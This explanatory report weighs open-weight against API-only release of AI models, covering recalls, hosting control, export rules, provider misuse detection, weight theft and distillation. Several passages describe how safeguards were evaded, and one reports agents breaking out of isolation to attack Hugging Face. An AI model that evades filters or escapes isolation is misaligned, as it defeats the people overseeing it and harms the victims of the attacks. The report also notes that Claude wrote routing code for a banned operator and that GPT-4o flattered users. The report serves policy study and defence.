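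The example also shows how competition can shorten a stage. Anthropic could decide how long to restrict its own model, but not when another company would publish a similar one. Z.ai also had rivals, since GLM-5.3 only tied with Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on a general index of ability. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months, while Z.ai took two weeks to release GLM-5.3, a far more capable model. Solaiman thought that substantial research into a model's social effects generally needed several weeks to several years.

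Thinking Machines replies that stages have to move quickly because lessons about defense soon go out of date. The argument is reasonable for patching known flaws, where a few weeks can help. It is less convincing for harms that take months to notice, and a company in a hurry could use it to justify almost any timetable. Published criteria would make it easier to tell whether a fast timetable is justified.

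### Who gets early access

Vetting also excludes people who could use the model well. Solaiman warns that gating leaves important decisions with the company that controls the model, and so further concentrates power. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six security firms that tested the model with Z.ai. All eight are Chinese, although the flaws they found included some in Windows, macOS and Android, which American companies develop.

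Small organisations are likely to fare worst, because they lack the reputation to pass vetting and the staff to apply. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of volunteer software who was using a commercial AI model that refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own project. Such a maintainer may need help as urgently as a large security firm.

A developer can share some of a model's benefits without giving everyone the model. Axios reports that Z.ai launched a programme that lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. The maintainers receive the findings, and Z.ai controls the scanning. This works well for defined tasks such as checking public code, but it does not help a hospital that cannot send out its records or a researcher who needs to examine the weights.

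Supporters of staging can also reply that the exclusion is temporary, as it was for GLM-5.3. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, with no planned end to the requirement. Z.ai's approach excluded people for less time, but it gave defenders only two weeks before attackers could download the same weights.

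## Whether released weights can be recalled or watched

All three views treat publishing weights as irreversible. That is true of the files, since nobody can make every holder delete their copy. But people may be unable to run a model they have downloaded, or may use it only through a hosting company that can monitor them and cut them off. A published model can therefore be less dispersed than it appears.

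### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. Users did not have to install anything or know about the problem.

Anthropic's withdrawal in 2026 was faster and much more disruptive. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its two most advanced models, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after agreeing to additional safeguards.

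American customers lost the models for 19 days although the order was not aimed at them, and none of them had a copy they could run instead. People who run open weights themselves do not risk losing access this way. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) also argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. So a provider can reliably withdraw a hosted model, but doing so reduces risk only to the extent that users lack a substitute.

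### Two failed recalls

Developers seldom try to recall open weights, but a Microsoft research team did in April 2024. It published the language model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then other people had the weights, and the licence let them share copies. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face again, and hosting companies later sold access to it.

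This was a weak test of recall, because Microsoft does not seem to have pursued the copies and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Meta tried harder in 2023, after someone leaked the weights of its LLaMA model, which it had shared only with approved researchers. It sent copyright notices to websites that helped people get the files, but copies kept circulating over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

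OpenAI would have the same problem on a larger scale with gpt-oss-120b, although its 3 million monthly downloads probably overstate the number of new holders. Even a few holders would be enough to defeat a recall. If 10,000 people had the weights and 99.9% of them deleted their copies, ten people would still have them, and any one of them could supply everyone else again.

Some researchers have looked for ways to recall a model after it has been downloaded. A developer can keep a few layers on its own server, lock the model to particular secure hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues found that attackers can often reconstruct small missing portions, that hardware locks need specialised equipment, and that the encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. A model that worked this way would also not be open-weight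 in the usual sense, because its users could not run it independently.

### Hardware limits on use

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and put its weights on Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports. Anyone may download the weights, but few people have enough memory to run them. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Loading them requires ten processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model requires more. Compressing the weights to a quarter of a byte each would still leave 700 gigabytes, too much for the desktop Mac that can just hold the smallest copy of GLM-5.3.

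This keeps Kimi K3 off home computers, but an organised group could rent the hardware. Sixteen processors would cost about $1,150 a day, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each. However, the rental company could ask who the customer is.

People with less hardware can use smaller models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top on a general index of ability, and the best one for a single processor scores 23 points below. How much protection that 23-point gap provides depends on whether a particular dangerous skill needs a large model, which a general index cannot show. Kimi K3 scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks, but British testers found its cyber skills far weaker than those of the American models.

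A large model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the larger one's output. The Decoder raises the possibility that Kimi K3 was itself trained this way on the output of other companies' models. Kimi K3's size may limit how many people run it, but more people could run a small model distilled from it.

Costs have also fallen quickly. According to Mozilla, the lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. If the cost of running a model as good as Kimi K3 fell at the same rate, the $1,150 a day would be about $19 after 45 months. This estimate is rough because Mozilla tracked hosts' prices rather than hardware costs, and prices can also rise. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, more than doubled its output price in August 2026.

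### Hosting companies

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They send requests to a company that runs the model on its own servers, much as they would with an API-only model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* argues that, for this reason, the distinction between a closed model behind an API and an open one in a customer's own data centre is becoming less useful. In terms of the solvent argument, the developer has lost control of the model, but the host has enclosed the use that goes through its servers.

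This hosted use is large and growing. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that in August 2026 open-weight models handled 56% of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, which directs requests from customers' software to various models. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used that month on OpenRouter, a similar service. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of a company announcement, puts the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic at 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier.

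These figures measure the share of hosted traffic that goes to open models, but control depends on the share of open-model use that goes through hosts, which they don't measure. Suppose hosts process 60 trillion words a month with open models. If people process another 20 trillion on their own machines, hosts can see 75% of the total. If people process 240 trillion that way, hosts can see only 20%. Both cases are consistent with the published shares.

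Nobody has a good estimate of how much of this use is private. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on data from three start-ups that host open models and from OpenRouter, because he has not seen the large cloud companies report open and closed models separately.

A host can filter requests, ban customers or stop offering a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. But the argument applies only to people who use those firms, and if one host bans them, they can try another with looser rules.

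Hosts may also do little to monitor for misuse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as report AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 experts from outside government. According to one of the papers, developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce sexual images of children.

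Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier to monitoring. Other barriers, including cost, customers' privacy and the lack of any incentive to report incidents, also apply to hosted models. Their report collects expert opinion and does not measure how much misuse hosts catch. It is reasonable evidence that monitoring is patchy, but not that better monitoring would fail.

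### Download sites

Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model or require people to request access. They could also check relatively few models and still cover most downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face had more than two million repositories in October 2025, so 1.5% would be roughly 30,000.

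Download counts are a poor guide to danger, though. The same analysis found that models with fewer than a billion weights, which are tiny by current standards, had received 83% of all downloads. A version fine-tuned for crime might have only a few dozen downloads and would be among the 98.5% that nobody had checked.

Models removed from one site can also reappear on another. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. The ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to find.

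Operators of download sites know little about what happens to a model after it is downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* assembled the weekly download history of 851,000 Hugging Face models, covering 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. Such a record shows which models attract interest, but not whether somebody ran a model once, used it for a year or never opened the file.

### How use restrictions disappear

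Some developers try to keep partial control through the licence by forbidding uses such as surveillance or weapons work, but most do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy.

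People who adapt a model with ethical restrictions often fail to pass those restrictions on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested this with a snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories from October 2025. They identified about a million links between models and the versions people had made from them by fine-tuning, merging, compression and other methods. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, through up to ten generations. They used a program to classify the licences. Judged against human classifications, it caught 91% of the restrictions, and 96% of those it flagged were real.

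The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, 59% display one after one generation, 35% after two and 7% after five. When people merged restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6% of the results carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models were restricted.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. The share of models for which this was possible fell to 38% after one generation, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth, and then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models from that generation on lack enough evidence for a decision.

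Licence terms carried over better in ordinary open-source software. Among Python packages that depend on strictly licensed ones, average licence strictness fell by about half after one dependency step, then levelled off. A software package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits the original model's abilities without any record of its licence terms.

Hugging Face could improve the records, but the effect would depend on the rule it used. In simulations, a rule that copied restrictions from parent to child models did not change the horizon when the site enforced it on fewer than half of the unlabelled models, because many of them had no labelled ancestor to copy from. When the rule instead required every developer to declare a licence, with a restrictive default, the average horizon was 8.5 generations at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

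The study covers one website at one time, and a restriction may still be legally binding after its label has disappeared. Better labels would help a hospital that wants to follow the rules, but they would not stop a criminal, who could ignore them. The results are therefore more relevant to accountability among honest users than to preventing deliberate harm.

### Tracing models without labels

Investigators can also look for evidence in the model itself. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. If software adds the signal while the model produces text, anyone running the model can switch that software off. Developers can instead build the signal into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for identifying output can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which removes parts of a model. People routinely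 do these things without meaning to hide a watermark.

Another method compares two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes fairly little compute and could help a developer prove that someone has broken a licence. Mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models each day. Existing methods also mostly do not cover merged models, distilled models or models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

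Developers have shown little interest in tracing techniques so far. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations, and none mentioned one. Even perfect tracing would work only on a model or output that an investigator had already obtained. It could help assign blame after an attack, but would not reveal an unnoticed private copy.

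### Legal powers over published weights

Export controls are the main power the US government has used so far. Cremean (2026) describes them as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology and information across borders. They fit published weights badly, because officials can order a company to keep its weights in the country only while the company alone has them. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration covered certain closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

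Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists likely chokepoints, inferred from the evidence above.

| Whom the order binds | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Prevent or delay publication | Developers in other countries |
| Download site | Remove a model and its recognisable copies | Private copies and file sharing |
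| Hosting company | End the service or require checks on customers | Foreign hosts and people with their own hardware |
| Seller or renter of processors | Keep some users from running the largest models | Small models and processors already sold |

Only the first order could prevent the weights from spreading. The others would make a published model harder to find or run, which would help more with a model like Kimi K3 than with one that fits on a laptop. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, and that this would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

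In the summer of 2026, some American officials floated export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

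China may have more influence over future open models, since its developers built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not that it is about to. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) finds that official statements support both openness and control, and that the government has not decided how to balance them. Export controls could stop the next Kimi or GLM from leaving China, but they would not remove the copies already abroad.

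In the United States, the right to free speech may limit what the government can do even before weights are published. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read billions of weights for that purpose, so a court might well treat them differently. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. Courts have required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge for other kinds of licensing.

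The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that does not comply. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The provider of an API-only model could comply with a recall. An open-weight provider could take down its own download page and close its hosted service, but could not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

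The Act excuses open-weight providers who use a free and open-source licence from some technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

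A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives those providers a way to show that they comply. Its signatories agree to choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they will release the model. For monitoring after release, the code suggests searching software repositories, public forums and social media for signs of how people are using the model. An open-weight provider can do this without seeing anyone's prompts, but it will find only the uses that people disclose.

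The people who make most derived models have few of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. Xu and colleagues also found that people who make derived models often leave no clear record of the original developer's terms.

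### What to measure

The most useful missing figures are the shares of open-weight use and misuse that run through hosts. Suppose hosts handle 70% of all use and 20% of misuse, and an order to drop a model reaches 90% of hosted traffic. The order would end 63% of use but only 18% of misuse, and both figures would fall if people switched to private copies. Cloud companies could supply the first share by reporting open and closed models separately. Police and security firms would have to record which model an attacker used and where it was running to supply the second.

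Researchers could also test recall directly. A developer could publish a harmless model, withdraw it a week later and ask the main websites to delete every copy. Researchers would then count the copies they could still find after a day, a month and a year. Trying this with both obscure and popular models would show whether an early recall can work.

Evaluators could track how long hardware remains a barrier by recording the cheapest machine that can run a model with a given dangerous skill. They would have to test compressed copies for that skill specifically, since compression might reduce it more or less than it reduces general ability.

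Tracing methods need blind trials, in which investigators try to identify the origins of fine-tuned, merged, distilled and deliberately disguised models. The trials should count false alarms as well as misses. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models would produce about 20,000 false matches in a search of two million repositories.

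## How well an API contains a model, and at what cost

A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw a model, but before it does, the model may help someone it should have refused, a rival may copy its skills, or a thief may take the weights. An API is therefore an enclosure that can leak. For misuse, the leak rate is the share of harmful attempts that get real help before the provider stops them. ECHA's standard would require a provider to prove any rate below 100%, and providers have published little that could serve as proof.

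### The provider's controls

A provider can check who its customers are, filter what they send and receive, monitor accounts, ban people, and patch or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff usually pick up suspicious activity from automated tools, partners or public sources, investigate it, identify the people behind it if they can, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Google similarly protects its Gemini models with filters, safeguards inside the model, and account bans.

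Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of how such controls perform. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the table draws on its cases.

| Control | What it achieved | How people got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location checks | Removed accounts that could not prove who held them | Resellers used false identities and sent traffic through American servers |
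| Filters | Blocked requests for help with a plan to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | A bird-flu researcher turned to older, weaker models with fewer safeguards |
| Account monitoring | Linked scattered accounts to a single organisation | Some traffic came through services that keep no record of content, and some came from honest customers' stolen keys |
| Bans | Cut off the accounts involved | One banned operator was back within days |

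### What providers have caught

In several of Anthropic's cases, attackers had already done a lot of damage. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. A French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

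It is discouraging that the ShinyHunters attackers used one victim's API key (the password that software uses to reach a model) for about three weeks, when one of their breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anyone checking the accounts behind these keys would have seen a legitimate customer's name.

Some misuse is also hard to detect from any single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and in two weeks of April 2026 these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play. The fraud was in the app, which told users they were talking to humans, so a filter that examined one message at a time could detect little.

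OpenAI has reported similar problems. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people may use different companies' models at different points in an operation, so each provider sees only part of it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence campaign, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other video models.

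Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on break-ins that Google's security firm, Mandiant, investigated. In May 2026 Google reported the first attack it believes someone used AI to develop against a previously unknown software flaw. Finding it early may have prevented its wide use. Investigators who start from an attack can find misuse that account monitoring missed, including misuse of another company's model.

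### Why bans do not give the leak rate

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They were only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it knew enough about them. But even a complete list of bans would leave out everyone who escaped notice:

| Share of malicious accounts caught | Accounts caught | Accounts missed |
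|---|---|---|
| 95% | 832 | 44 |
| 50% | 832 | 832 |
| 10% | 832 | 7,488 |

The published figure is consistent with every row. If it fell to 400 the following year, misuse might have halved or detection might have worsened. Anthropic's September cases are no better as a sample, because the company chose them for being notable and says they are not typical.

Filters also let some worrying requests through by design. Anthropic's biology filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A customer of an unauthorised reseller spent about an hour using Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the work aimed to weaken a virus in mice. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the filter barely interfered.

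Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot identify the intentions of an expert whose work could lead to either a drug or a poison, and that the safest way to offer advanced biology skills is to limit them to vetted users. It does not conclude that Claude has brought biological attacks closer. Vetting would reduce the leak rate by letting fewer people into the enclosure. This is a reasonable response to this kind of research, but it also means accepting that an API open to the public cannot contain every skill.

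### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights turns an API-only model into something close to an open-weight one, at least for the thief. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
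| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, making the theft a top priority |

"Securing AI Model Weights" concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, its highest security level. Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aiming to stop criminals and most corporate spies, but did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

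One of its measures limited how fast data could leave the servers that hold the weights. This works because weights are much larger than answers. A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second would allow about 16,000 words of text each second, but a thief would need 175 days to remove a model the size of GLM-5.3, which takes up 1,508 gigabytes. Compressing the model to 467 gigabytes first would reduce the time to 54 days, which would still give the provider a good chance to notice.

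Thieves may find it easier to attack the companies around a provider than the provider itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group had already stolen API keys from one AI company, but it never reached the model or broke into Anthropic's own systems. It wanted access to the model rather than its weights, though a group seeking weights might also start with a supplier.

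The chance of theft also grows with the number of companies that hold similar models. If each of ten companies has an independent 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. A careful company therefore cannot keep a dangerous skill enclosed by protecting its own model if a less careful rival has a model with the same skill.

A model can also damage outside systems while its weights stay in place, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

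### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can distil a model by training on its answers, which transfers some of the model's skill without the weights. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies that distil its models covertly and without permission, usually through fake accounts because it does not sell access to Claude in China.

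In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but when Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

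The September report accused seven companies and gave larger totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

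Public accusations and bans did not end the practice. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The totals also changed a good deal as Anthropic learned more. In June it had linked nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. That count covered April to June, so traffic may have surged in July, or Anthropic may have later linked more accounts to Alibaba. If Anthropic had missed accounts, a provider can badly undercount even a campaign it knows about.

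The accused companies have said little. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond in February. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold China back. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

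The day before Anthropic published that report, China's commerce ministry called similar accusations from the US government groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts to extract its models' abilities, and attributes them to private companies worldwide.

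Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from partners. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its evidence is also stronger on who collected the answers than on how much those answers improved the companies' models. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. In July, before the September figures, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

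Skills that leak this way may end up in open weights. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff considered less well protected. If this account is right, some of the skills in GLM-5.3's public weights came from APIs that were supposed to contain them. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. Solvents do not leak like this, because a competitor cannot learn how to make more of a solvent from a spill.

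### What the enclosure costs its users

Factories use energy to recover solvent. API access has other drawbacks, which affect users even if the model behind the API is harmless.

The most obvious drawback is that providers refuse harmless work. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Broad exclusions have a similar effect. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its regional rules exclude the civilian projects along with the rest.

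Users also lose privacy, because a provider has to see their activity to monitor it. Anthropic argues that to offer advanced biology capabilities safely, it must keep some data and check users' institutions. A laboratory may therefore have to choose between keeping its results confidential and using the best model.

An API user may not know which company is reading their data. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. The forwarded material included surveillance footage, companies' internal code and working passwords. 林 advises businesses to ask which companies will actually process their requests, where the data will be kept and whether anyone will train on it, all of which people who run open weights on their own machines already know.

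API customers also depend on the provider. They can lose a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, and the provider can change the product to deal with other people's misuse. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, and Fable 5.1 prevents new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that its reasoning depends on. These changes are meant to make distillation harder, but honest developers who used the full reasoning or edited conversations this way also have to adapt. Customers also have to guard their API keys, since a thief can use a stolen key to run attacks at their expense and in their name.

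Finally, one failure can reach every user at once, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. Suppose 500 clinics each run their own copy of a model, and each copy is down 0.5% of the time. On average, two or three clinics are without the model at any moment, and they can send urgent work to the others. If all 500 instead use a single provider that is down equally often, they all lose the model at the same time, for about 44 hours a year. The total downtime is the same, but the shared outage is much harder to work around.

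### Repairing the leaks

People who favor API-only release can acknowledge all these leaks and still argue that a provider can fix them, whereas nobody can fix every copy of a published model. A provider may also learn about an attack from its own records and warn the victims, as Anthropic did after the ShinyHunters break-ins.

Repairs to safeguards have had some success. Zhipu gave up on Fable after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and the bird-flu researcher had to use models that Anthropic judged capable of little more than clerical help. But both turned to less protected alternatives, so one provider's repair may achieve little if others leave the same gap open.

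The chikungunya case is less encouraging. The researcher had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and built a system that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit the results of the chikungunya research.

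Bans achieve more if the provider notices misuse quickly. If a group works undetected for 30 days, loses its accounts and returns 3 days later, it loses only 9% of its time. If the provider took 3 days to notice, the group would lose half its time.

A provider can close the gap that a thief or distiller used, but it cannot retrieve the stolen weights or the rival model, or give the North African agency its records back. As with PCB transformers, someone also has to notice a leak before it can be repaired. The ability to make repairs is therefore a good argument for APIs where harm comes from continued use of the model, as in a long-running fraud, but a much weaker one where a single success is enough to cause the harm.

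### What providers would have to publish

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and similar crimes is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited. Providers hold much of the missing information and could publish more of it without naming customers or explaining how to evade their controls.

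Blind tests would give the most direct estimate of the leak rate. Outside testers would open ordinary accounts, make a known number of harmful attempts and record how many got useful help. They would report each kind of harm separately. If 300 attempts of one kind all failed, the true leak rate for that kind could still be as high as 1%. Testers would also have to change their approach over time, as real attackers do.

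Providers could also compare their bans with misuse that other people discover. Suppose a provider has caught 800 malicious accounts, and investigators working from victims' computers independently find 100 accounts that used the same model. If 40 of the 100 were already on the provider's list, the provider probably catches about 40% of malicious accounts, which implies roughly 2,000 in total and 1,200 missed. The true number missed is probably higher, because careless attackers are easier for both groups to find.

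For each confirmed case of misuse, a provider should report the time between the first harmful request and the ban, what the attacker did in between, and whether the same people came back. Average detection times would not be enough, since the slowest detections may account for most of the damage.

The drawbacks of API-only release need figures too. A provider could have outsiders review a random sample of refused requests and report how many were legitimate. It could also publish the number of bans it reversed on appeal, the length of each outage and the notice it gave before retiring a model. An outside auditor could test how well the provider protects the weights and publish only the RAND security level it met, since details of the defences would help thieves.

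## Whether dangerous capability can be left out of a model

Nobody can recall published weights, and even a carefully run API leaks. A developer who cannot count on enclosure can try to make the model less dangerous, as a chemist replaces a toxic solvent with a milder one. Trained refusals only hide dangerous knowledge. Data filtering might do better, because it removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it.

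A model that lacked a dangerous skill would be safer under any form of release. Thieves who copied its weights would not get the skill, and rivals could not acquire the skill by training their own models on its answers.

### Filtering, step by step

A modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used software to remove text related to biological weapons:

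1. They started with 24,453 documents of the kind they wanted to remove and had a language model list the key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
3. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material.
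4. The team removed the documents that scored above a threshold.
5. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining text and compared them with a model trained on everything.

They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the third step and removed every document the word search had flagged, which came to more than 8% of documents. The language model was more selective, clearing nearly half of the flagged documents in the last phase of training, where the team used it.

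Running the filter took 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. That share should fall as models grow, because filtering work depends only on the amount of text, while training work also depends on the size of the model. With ten times as many weights and the same text, the share would be about 0.08%. The computing required is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from filtering.

There is also good reason to expect filtering to last longer than refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 research that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. An attacker needs only enough examples to change the behaviour of a model trained to refuse. If filtering kept the model from learning the facts, the attacker has to find them and teach them to it.

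### What the filtered models could and could not do

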